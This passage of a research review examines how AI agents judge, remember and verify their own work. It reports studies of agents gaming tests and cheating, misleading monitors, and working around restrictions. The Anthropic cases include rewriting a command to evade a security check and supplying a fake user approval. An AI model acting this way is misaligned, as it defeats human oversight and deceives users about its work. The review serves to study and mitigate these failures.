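Shared weights alone don't explain the result. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. When author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the original judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies towards the same misreading of the rubric. They didn't test that explanation directly, and with only 23 essays in each condition, a gap that isn't significant could still be real.

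Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems with known answers and judge its own work without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to make the answers it approved more likely. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which left many wrong answers to approve. On a related problem set where the model could reason and was right about 84% of the time, the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy was less than 9 percentage points. Letting a model approve its own answers is therefore most dangerous on tasks it often gets wrong.

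The effect also appeared without training. Zhou had an even smaller model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and select one that it judged correct. The share of programs that passed hidden tests was 27% when the model judged a single program and 29% when it chose from 16, but the gap between its approval rate and this pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. A harness that keeps the draft its critic rates highest can therefore favor drafts whose errors the critic misses.

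### Do teams of agents solve the problem?

Several agents might catch what one misses, even if they all use the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Its safety score was the share of cases it caught.

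With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and about 1 and 5 points with two other models. Since the single agent had the same weights as the team, blind spots in the weights can't explain these differences.

Transcripts suggested diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts, tested the complete program less often, and were less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients.

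Critique didn't reliably help, whether the programmers reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone or each programmer had a separate reviewer. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems made no reliable difference. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better on the sepsis task. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

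The table shows the estimated percentage-point gain in safety score over an ordinary team across five models. The second task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
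| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

A lead alone did not solve the problem in general, since it made almost no difference on the news task. Both tasks also forced a choice between safety and another goal, so the scores partly measure the agents' priorities as well as their ability to find faults. Still, the results show that adding reviewers can fail for reasons other than correlated errors, because each agent may leave responsibility for the whole system to someone else.

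### A fresh context

Starting the review in a new conversation takes little effort, and Khullar and colleagues' experiment supports it well, because placing the patch in a fresh context gave clearly better ratings. The essay experiment also suggests that this helps.

Direct evidence that a fresh context finds more faults is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song measured performance by F1, which combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults found. A fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in that session scored 21.7%. The fresh session scored significantly higher than the second review, but not significantly higher than the single review.

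Song also excluded one of three runs of the single review because the records couldn't be confirmed as unedited model output. Song inserted the errors, so the experiment may understate how much a fresh context helps with mistakes that a model makes itself.

A fresh context can't remove a misreading that comes from the model's weights. The critic that took the median to be 3 will do so again in a new conversation. It can do better if it works out its own answer before judging the draft, provided it can solve the problem. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, a judge told to recompute the answer accepted 72% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first.

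That judge had an unusual advantage because it could solve 93% of the problems, while the author had to answer without reasoning. On the programming problems, the same rule reduced the gap between approval and test results for a model with 8 billion weights but slightly increased it for one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

### A different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for using a different model as the critic. It tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers a critic accepted were kept. The gain was largest when the critic came from a different model family than the author, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The more a critic's own solutions resembled the author's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

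Training models to reason made them less useful as critics of their own answers but more useful as critics of answers from other model families. One explanation for the drop in self-criticism's usefulness is that these models already do much of the checking while writing a solution. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

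A smaller experiment shows that a critic with the same weights as the author can also be too harsh. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revised any answer that a reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Final answers right | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
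| None | 52 | – | – |
| Another copy of the author | 58 | 85% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI | 64 | 56% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model | 52 | 4% | 0% |

The author ignored most of the false rejections from the copy of itself, which limited the harm. It changed a right answer in three cases, each time to a wrong one. The difference between 58 and 64 isn't statistically significant, but the difference in false rejections is. The reviewers also differed in ability, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to using a reviewer from another model family.

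Other results suggest that choosing a critic from a different model family has only a modest effect. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the effect can be small. If both models have error rates of 10%, the lower correlation reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the new critic has an error rate of 15%, shared errors are 4.3%, slightly more than the original 4.2%.

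Critics from several model families can also accept the same convincing error. After Zhou's model had trained on its own judgements, a critic from the Gemma family accepted 92% of its wrong answers, up from 76%. Even when models from three families all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed. A developer choosing a critic should therefore consider first how accurately it judges the particular author model's work, and then its family.

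### Evidence from running the work

A critic that runs the work gets evidence from outside the model, which is how Anthropic's evaluator caught faults despite sharing the agent's weights. The sepsis experiment offers some support for this remedy. Statistically, 76% of the safety lead's benefit was explained by whether any agent tested the complete program, found harm and tried to fix it. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the figure doesn't prove that testing caused the improvement. On the news task, the same behaviours explained little of the difference between teams and single agents.

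A test that the model writes itself can repeat the model's misreading. In the median example, the author would expect 3 and its faulty function would pass. The expected result has to come from somewhere else, such as the user, a specification or an existing test suite. When such a source is available, the evidence favours running the work over asking for another opinion. A fresh context is also sensible because it adds little overhead, and a different model is worth using if a trial shows that it judges the author's work more accurately.

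None of these studies compared all three remedies on the same long agent task. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts with few turns, and Lu and colleagues left multi-turn work for future research. Every team that Srinivasan and colleagues tested ran on a single Claude model, so it isn't known whether a safety lead from another family would catch more. It also isn't known how strongly self-attribution bias affects an agent after compaction has replaced its earlier turns with a summary.

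## What happens when an agent learns from its own records?

A misreading shared by an author and a critic can spoil one piece of work, and if the agent records it as a lesson, it can spoil later tasks as well. Reflexion used its lessons only for new attempts at the same task, but many agents now apply lessons from one task to different ones.

The agent attempts a task, and a program, a person or a model judges the result. The agent then writes a lesson or a procedure based on the record of the attempt. When a similar task arrives, the harness finds the lesson and adds it to the prompt. The agent records that attempt too, so its later lessons partly reflect its earlier ones.

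### How an error enters and why it lasts

An error can enter at any point in this loop. The judge may count a failure as a success, the agent may blame the wrong cause, or the harness may retrieve a sound lesson for a task it doesn't fit. A lesson can also go out of date. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign because it still looks relevant to the current task.

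Suppose a coding agent has a tool for searching a company's documents, and the search server goes down for ten minutes. The agent's calls fail, so it completes the task by reading the files one by one. It stores the lesson that the search tool is broken. On the next task, it retrieves this lesson and succeeds without calling the tool, but takes longer than necessary.

After eight such tasks, the lesson has eight recorded successes and no failures. One memory system, described below, rates the reliability of a stored skill as (successes + 1) / (uses + 2), which would give this lesson 0.9. A single successful search would refute the lesson, but the agent no longer searches. An agent that wrongly believes a tool works will correct the mistake when it calls the tool and sees the error. Memory of this kind is thus likely to keep false warnings longer than false recommendations.

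If the agent ignores the warning at random in a fraction ε of its tasks, it tries the tool again after 1/ε tasks on average, or 50 tasks when ε is 2%. When ε is zero, it never tries the tool again. RetroAgent's bonus for rarely used lessons doesn't solve this, because it makes the agent try neglected lessons rather than actions that a lesson rules out.

Deleting the lesson may not be enough either. By then the agent has eight records of reading files one by one, and it may conclude from them that this is the best method. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction":

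stored lesson → attempt guided by it → record of the attempt → new lesson with the same error

### Three ways to keep lessons

*ExpeL*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), is an early method for learning across tasks. The agent works through a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. GPT-4 then edits a list of general rules, either by comparing a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or by looking for patterns in successes on different tasks. Each new rule starts with a count of two, which rises when GPT-4 endorses or edits the rule and falls when GPT-4 disagrees with it. A rule is removed when its count reaches zero.

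Two methods from 2025 differ mainly in what they remove:

| Method | What it writes | What it retrieves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | General rules from comparing attempts | All the rules, plus successful attempts at similar tasks | Rules whose count reaches zero |
| ReasoningBank | Up to three lessons per attempt, from successes and failures | The lessons from the most similar earlier task | Nothing |
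| Agentic Context Engineering | Short entries with counts of how often they helped or misled | The whole collection | Near-duplicates, and old or little-used entries when the collection gets too long |

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent's own model judges each attempt without seeing the right answer. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, a memory built from these attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On real software issues, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's resolution rate from 54.0% to 57.4%.

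On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from one earlier task to the prompt helped more than adding lessons from four. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one task and 44.4% with lessons from four. Leaving out the lessons from failures lowered the rate from 49.7% to 46.5%.

Agentic Context Engineering addresses a different problem, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call context collapse. A model that rewrites its whole memory after each task may suddenly lose most of its contents. In one run of an earlier method, the memory shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

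Their method therefore never rewrites the whole collection. One copy of the model attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the collection. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the method raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.5%, using only signals such as whether the model's code ran. In a separate test on the easier AppWorld tasks, it scored 70.3% with these small updates and 56.9% without them. A successor method, described in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also revises the procedure for building the memory. The paper reports that it needed 4.8 times fewer attempts in training.

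The gains depend on the feedback the agent gets. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without memory. When it learned as it went, it scored 76.7% if it saw the correct answers afterwards and 67.3% if it didn't. Its scores on financial calculations improved either way, so learning without the correct answers isn't always harmful.

### Agents copy the records they retrieve

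Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when wrong records accumulate. They used three agents based mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four similar records for each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding its own attempts to memory.

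| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what matches the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents performed worse when they kept every record than when they did not learn from their records at all, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. The last rule relies on an oracle label, so its results show what a nearly perfect filter could achieve.

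The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. That alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. A control experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, it did better at once. The performance gap between the ordinary and corrected memories widened over time under the two looser rules but narrowed under the strict one, and after about 2,000 tasks under the strict rule the agent did slightly better with the ordinary memory.

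ReasoningBank's results seem to contradict this. Its judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results. One likely reason is that ReasoningBank stores general advice, which an agent can't copy as directly as a finished output. It also learns from attempts judged to be failures, so a wrong verdict changes the kind of lesson it writes. However, the simulated judges made random mistakes, and a real judge may make the same mistake every time, as in the search-tool example.

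Zhang and colleagues' test of deliberately harmful lessons has a similar limitation. On the financial labelling task, making one update in five harmful lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.1%, while making every update harmful lowered it to 66.7%. Occasional bad advice evidently does little damage when most of the rest is good. It's less clear that the same holds for a single false belief that keeps producing supporting records.

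### Are written lessons worth keeping?

Wang and colleagues compared kinds of memory over ten rounds, using three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. In each round, the agent learned from 50 training tasks, and the researchers then froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents with no memory succeeded 40.6% of the time. Agents that stored written lessons reached 49.0%, and agents that stored only trajectories and outcomes reached 53.5%. Adding lessons to the trajectories and outcomes lowered the average to 49.3%.

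The best method, Anti-Persistence, reached 59.9%. It stores trajectories and outcomes, writes fresh guidance for the current task when that seems useful, and throws the guidance away afterwards. A direct test kept the method the same but stored the guidance for later tasks:

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
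| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

With stored guidance, Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse on ALFWorld than with no memory (29.3%). The stronger model lost much less. ExpeL's results were similarly mixed when the researchers ran it on these models. It beat the agent without memory in six of the nine combinations, but it cut Llama 4 Scout's success rate on ALFWorld to 7.2%.

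These results show that stored lessons can do harm, but not that errors lead to further errors. To investigate that, the researchers traced each new lesson back to the earlier lessons that were in the prompt when the agent produced the records behind it. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons that descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. This is only a correlation, because the agent may simply keep retrieving the same lessons for hard tasks.

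### Memory that drifts from the user's aims

A lesson can raise the measured success rate and still be bad for the user. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B over 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

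The researchers also wrote histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, covering 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In over 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action that had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business. No model did so without the histories. The histories were designed to tempt the models, so these rates don't show how often ordinary memory would have this effect.

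Memory can also weaken a model's refusals even when the lessons have nothing to do with safety. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B gathered strategies from three rounds of fixing software issues. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Telling the agent that memories were for reference only, and that it must decide independently, raised refusals to 66.9%. Because the comparison agent had no memory at all, the lessons' content may matter less than the presence of a long set of instructions about completing tasks.

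### Admitting confirmed lessons and revising old ones

Xiong and colleagues' results with the strict rule show that a good outside check can turn a harmful memory into a useful one. They also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results when retrieved, and found that this needs a reliable check at least as much as adding records does. With true answers as the check, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on the hospital records task and from 63.3% to 67.7% on the network attack task. With a language model as the check, accuracy on the network attack task fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because the model sometimes deleted good examples.

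Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, require more evidence before a lesson becomes a skill the agent can call. The same pattern must appear in several separate episodes, and the steps that used it must have a higher estimated value than other steps. Those values start from a final score given by a program or a user. The system then updates each skill's reliability with the formula from the search-tool example and retires skills that perform badly. The agent's success rate rose from 38.5% to 53.9% on software engineering and from 12.3% to 26.2% on finding information. The software scores are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests a set of about 26 tasks and a gain of only four tasks. The comparison also covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the evidence requirement contributed.

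However, outcome checks can miss a false lesson when the agent still succeeds. The agent that avoided the search tool completed its tasks, so each success would count in favour of the false lesson. Wang and colleagues tested AutoRefine, a method that scores lessons by how often they appear in successful attempts and periodically removes the lowest-scoring ones. It did better than plain lesson storage in one of six settings and worse in four, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

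The harness needs to test a warning such as "the search tool is broken" directly. It could store the date and the error message with the warning, and call the tool again after a set time. This takes one extra call, whereas a false warning slows down every task.

### A test of long-run learning

Wang and colleagues' design is a good starting point because testing with a frozen memory separates what the agent learned before the test from what it learns during it. But 500 training tasks are few for an agent that may work for months. A longer test could run for several thousand tasks and compare agents that store nothing, raw records, all lessons, or only lessons confirmed by an outside outcome. Another group could store only confirmed lessons and recheck old ones on a schedule.

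The researchers would plant a false warning about a working tool early on. In half the runs, they would later delete the warning but keep the records the agent had made under its influence. If the warning then reappeared more often than in runs where it had never been planted, that would be causal evidence of error reproduction. They would also change the environment halfway through, for example by repairing a broken tool, and measure how long each agent took to notice.

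The main result would be each agent's lead over the agent without memory. A growing lead would mean that the memory is still improving the agent, a steady lead that the improvement has levelled off, and a shrinking lead that it is reversing. The frozen tests should include harmful requests and cases where a high rating conflicts with the user's interests, because success rates alone would not have revealed the refund problem.

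One unlucky incident can change an agent's behaviour, so the test needs many runs with the tasks in different orders, and the worst runs matter as much as the average. It also needs more test tasks than the 100 that Wang and colleagues used for WebShop, or chance variation could hide a slow decline.

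## What happens when an agent pursues the signal instead of the task?

The customer-service agent that began granting refunds was pursuing high ratings at the expense of the business. An agent can do the same within a single task, without any stored lessons. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. It is possible because every check covers only part of what the user wants, and even a sound verifier checks only the rule it implements.

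A single answer may pass a weak check by luck, but an agent that revises until it passes is searching for any answer the check will accept, whether or not it is correct.

### How retrying selects for programs that fit the tests

Suppose the tests for the median function use only the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4. After a few failures, the agent mistakenly writes a program that averages the smallest and largest numbers. The program returns the correct medians, 2 and 2.5, so the tests pass and the loop ends with the mistake uncorrected. For the list 1, 2, 12, the program returns 6.5 instead of 2.

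Let g be the chance that an attempt produces a correct program, and h the chance that it produces a wrong program that passes. If attempts are independent and the loop stops at the first pass, the chance that it returns a wrong program within k attempts is

h / (g + h) × [1 − (1 − g − h)^k]

The table compares an easier task (g = 10%) with a harder one (g = 1%). In both, h is 5%.

| Attempts allowed | Easier task: correct | Easier task: wrong but passing | Harder task: correct | Harder task: wrong but passing |
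|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 25.7% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 26.8% | 7.7% | 38.4% |

With one attempt, the agent usually fails and the user knows it. Allowing ten attempts turns many of those visible failures into successes, but it turns others into wrong programs that pass unnoticed. On the harder task, five out of six passing programs are wrong. Feedback can make this worse by raising h, because when an error message includes the expected output, the agent can just return that output for that input.

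### Two ways a loop can go wrong

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) use "in-context reward hacking" in *ImpossibleBench* to mean reward hacking that happens while a model is in use rather than during training. They take the term from Alexander Pan and colleagues' 2024 paper *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*.

One way an agent can pursue the signal is by changing its output. Suppose an agent writes a post for a company, counts the replies, and rewrites the post to get more. If anger attracts replies, each version may be a little angrier than the last, although nobody asked for that, because the agent revises only to get more replies and doesn't consider the company's reputation. The essays that GPT-3.5 revised to suit its own judge drifted in a similar way.

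The agent can also start to consider actions that the user would never have approved, even though its goal stays the same. Suppose it gets a permission error while trying to update a customer's record. It could ask the user for access or look for someone else's password. If it keeps going until the error disappears, either step counts as progress.

### How often agents game their checks

Zhong and colleagues measured reward hacking by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so a correct program always failed, and any pass meant the agent had violated the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the real software issues when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems with one wrong result.

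An agent that passes these tasks wasn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. It may have decided that the tests showed what the user really wanted. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair the task openly. Their benchmark uses tasks that look possible and make clear that the agent should work independently. Most also contain a clue to material the agent shouldn't use, such as a colleague's answer. Trying to use that material counts as cheating, but just finding the clue doesn't.

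The table shows their results for nine agents from 2026. The last column averages ten categories, including mathematics, writing and games.

| Agent | Cheating in software engineering | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |
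| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |

These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent, so they are much higher than the rates to expect in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally. A long task can involve hundreds of completions, so the share of tasks affected can be much higher. If each task takes 200 completions and each incident falls in a different task, 0.01% of completions would be 2% of tasks. The figure also excludes any incidents the monitors missed.

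### Where stronger models do worse, and where they do better

To game a check, an agent has to find a shortcut and then use it:

P(hack) = P(finds a shortcut) × P(uses it once found)

More capable agents should be better at finding shortcuts. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did. The older models also acted less often on the clues they found, so better searching doesn't fully explain why the newer models used more clues.

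In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited passing attempts at real benchmarks, including many on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software issues. They counted a violation only when the record showed that the agent had knowingly exploited the benchmark or misrepresented its work. Among Anthropic's models, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

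The test conditions differed between models, so some of these changes may reflect different access to the answers. At Anthropic, the rate fell from 67% to 11% even on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, so the fall isn't simply due to Fable 5.1 passing fewer tasks.

Some newer models also exploit tasks less often in other comparisons. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never exploited the tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time.

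The improvement may be narrow. GPT-6 Astra had no violations on SWE-Bench Pro and none in CheatBench's software category, yet it cheated in 90% of the mathematical research tasks and all of the timed calculation tasks. Perhaps its training discouraged one familiar kind of shortcut without teaching a general rule about honest work.

A low cheating rate can also mean that the model recognised the test. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Phan and colleagues, who tested earlier models, found no less cheating in attempts where the agent said it suspected a test of its honesty.

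The same doubt applies to developers' own audits. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. Anthropic published little about whether the model would have behaved worse without that awareness.

### A block can be a fault or an instruction

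When a website refuses an agent's request, the refusal may be a fault to fix, such as an expired link or a wrongly formatted command, or an instruction to stop because the owner doesn't want the agent to go further. Both can produce the same short error message. Developers want agents to persist through faults, but an agent trained to persist may treat an instruction to stop as another fault to fix.

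Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of what this can lead to, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and servers. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that required an access token or a fee, got around limits on its web-fetching tool, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also submitted sensitive forms, including an invented tip to a police department.

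Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs they came from. "Most" therefore refers to the cases that Anthropic identified. These wouldn't include attempts in which Claude met a restriction and stopped, so the finding doesn't show how often Claude respects a block.

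The system card describes cases in which the two readings are easier to separate. In one, a malfunctioning security check blocked every version-control command, so Fable 5.1 rewrote a command to keep the check from recognising it. The model was right that the check was faulty, but that didn't give it permission to evade the check. In another, a deletion that would free computing power required the user's explicit approval. This was plainly an instruction to wait, but Fable 5.1 tried to meet the requirement by supplying a quotation the user had never written.

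A harness can reduce the ambiguity by labeling each refusal as a policy or an error and naming who can lift it. In serious cases, it can end the task instead of returning a message that the agent could try to work around. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

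### Hiding the tests and closing shortcuts

An agent can't easily fit its program to tests it never sees. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. The main difficulty with hiding tests is that the results an agent can use to game its score also help it find real mistakes. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the ordinary tasks. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

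A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others for the final evaluation, as RLEF did in training. Hidden tests matter most in large projects. *SpecBench* (2026) covers programs of up to 110,000 lines and attributes reward hacking in them to features built in isolation rather than to tampering with tests, so write-protecting the tests wouldn't prevent it.

Developers also have to keep agents from looking up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving a published fix. Scores fell sharply when Cursor restricted access to the repository's history and the internet, because blocking a shortcut removes false passes without helping the agent solve the tasks. Luo and colleagues saw a similar drop when the model changed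 instead of the environment. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of them.

Blocking the route an agent used to reach protected information may not be enough to keep it out. In three case studies, Luo and colleagues found that an agent could still reach the same information by another route after a repair. They therefore ran new attempts after each repair and audited any that passed. With the final repairs, no attempt reached the protected information and every pass was legitimate. This is good evidence that the procedure works, though only on a few tasks.

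A model can also read the agent's record and look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on issues involving several files. Some agents misled the monitor by claiming that their changes were necessary for compatibility with older software.

### Clearer instructions and permission to stop

Changing an agent's instructions takes little effort and can greatly reduce cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a stricter one, which told it to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification, and not to shape its code around the tests. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On real software issues, a stricter prompt helped less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

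Later models also respond unevenly to instructions against cheating. One such instruction lowered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a similar instruction lowered its rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). Phan and colleagues also found that reminders to work independently often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with one of them. In another of their tasks, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action.

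Letting an agent report that a task is impossible gives it a way to finish without cheating. Otherwise, an agent that follows the specification can only keep failing until its attempts run out. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help when they found an error in it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on ordinary tasks, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It is still one of the best-supported remedies because it addresses the pressure to cheat that the feedback loop creates, though developers need to test it on the model they use.

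### Limiting retries

Averaged over the models that Zhong and colleagues tested, letting agents submit more than once raised their success on ordinary issues from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. If b is the share of tasks with contradictory tests, and a false pass does as much harm as a real pass does good, retries are worthwhile when

3(1 − b) > 5b

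This holds if b is below 37.5%, which is likely in most projects. If a false pass does ten times as much harm, the limit drops to about 6%.

The best time to stop may depend on what the agent has already found. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had agents play a series of games with a memory of the earlier ones. Models often needed several games to discover a shortcut, but a model that had used one almost always did so again. Each model played only 20 series, so the exact pattern is uncertain. A sensible response is to end an attempt as soon as a monitor finds a hack and restart without that attempt in the prompt.

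### Changing the training

Reinforcement learning can teach reward hacking if the training tasks reward it. SpecBench cites Thaman's finding that such training raised exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%. Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks in the training of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials. The behaviour then spread to computer-use tasks outside the training set. Anthropic checked every environment of this type and removed the affected ones from future training runs.

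The same model cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Anthropic model, yet it averaged 46% on CheatBench. The two evaluations differ too much for a direct comparison, but good behaviour in training evidently didn't carry over everywhere.

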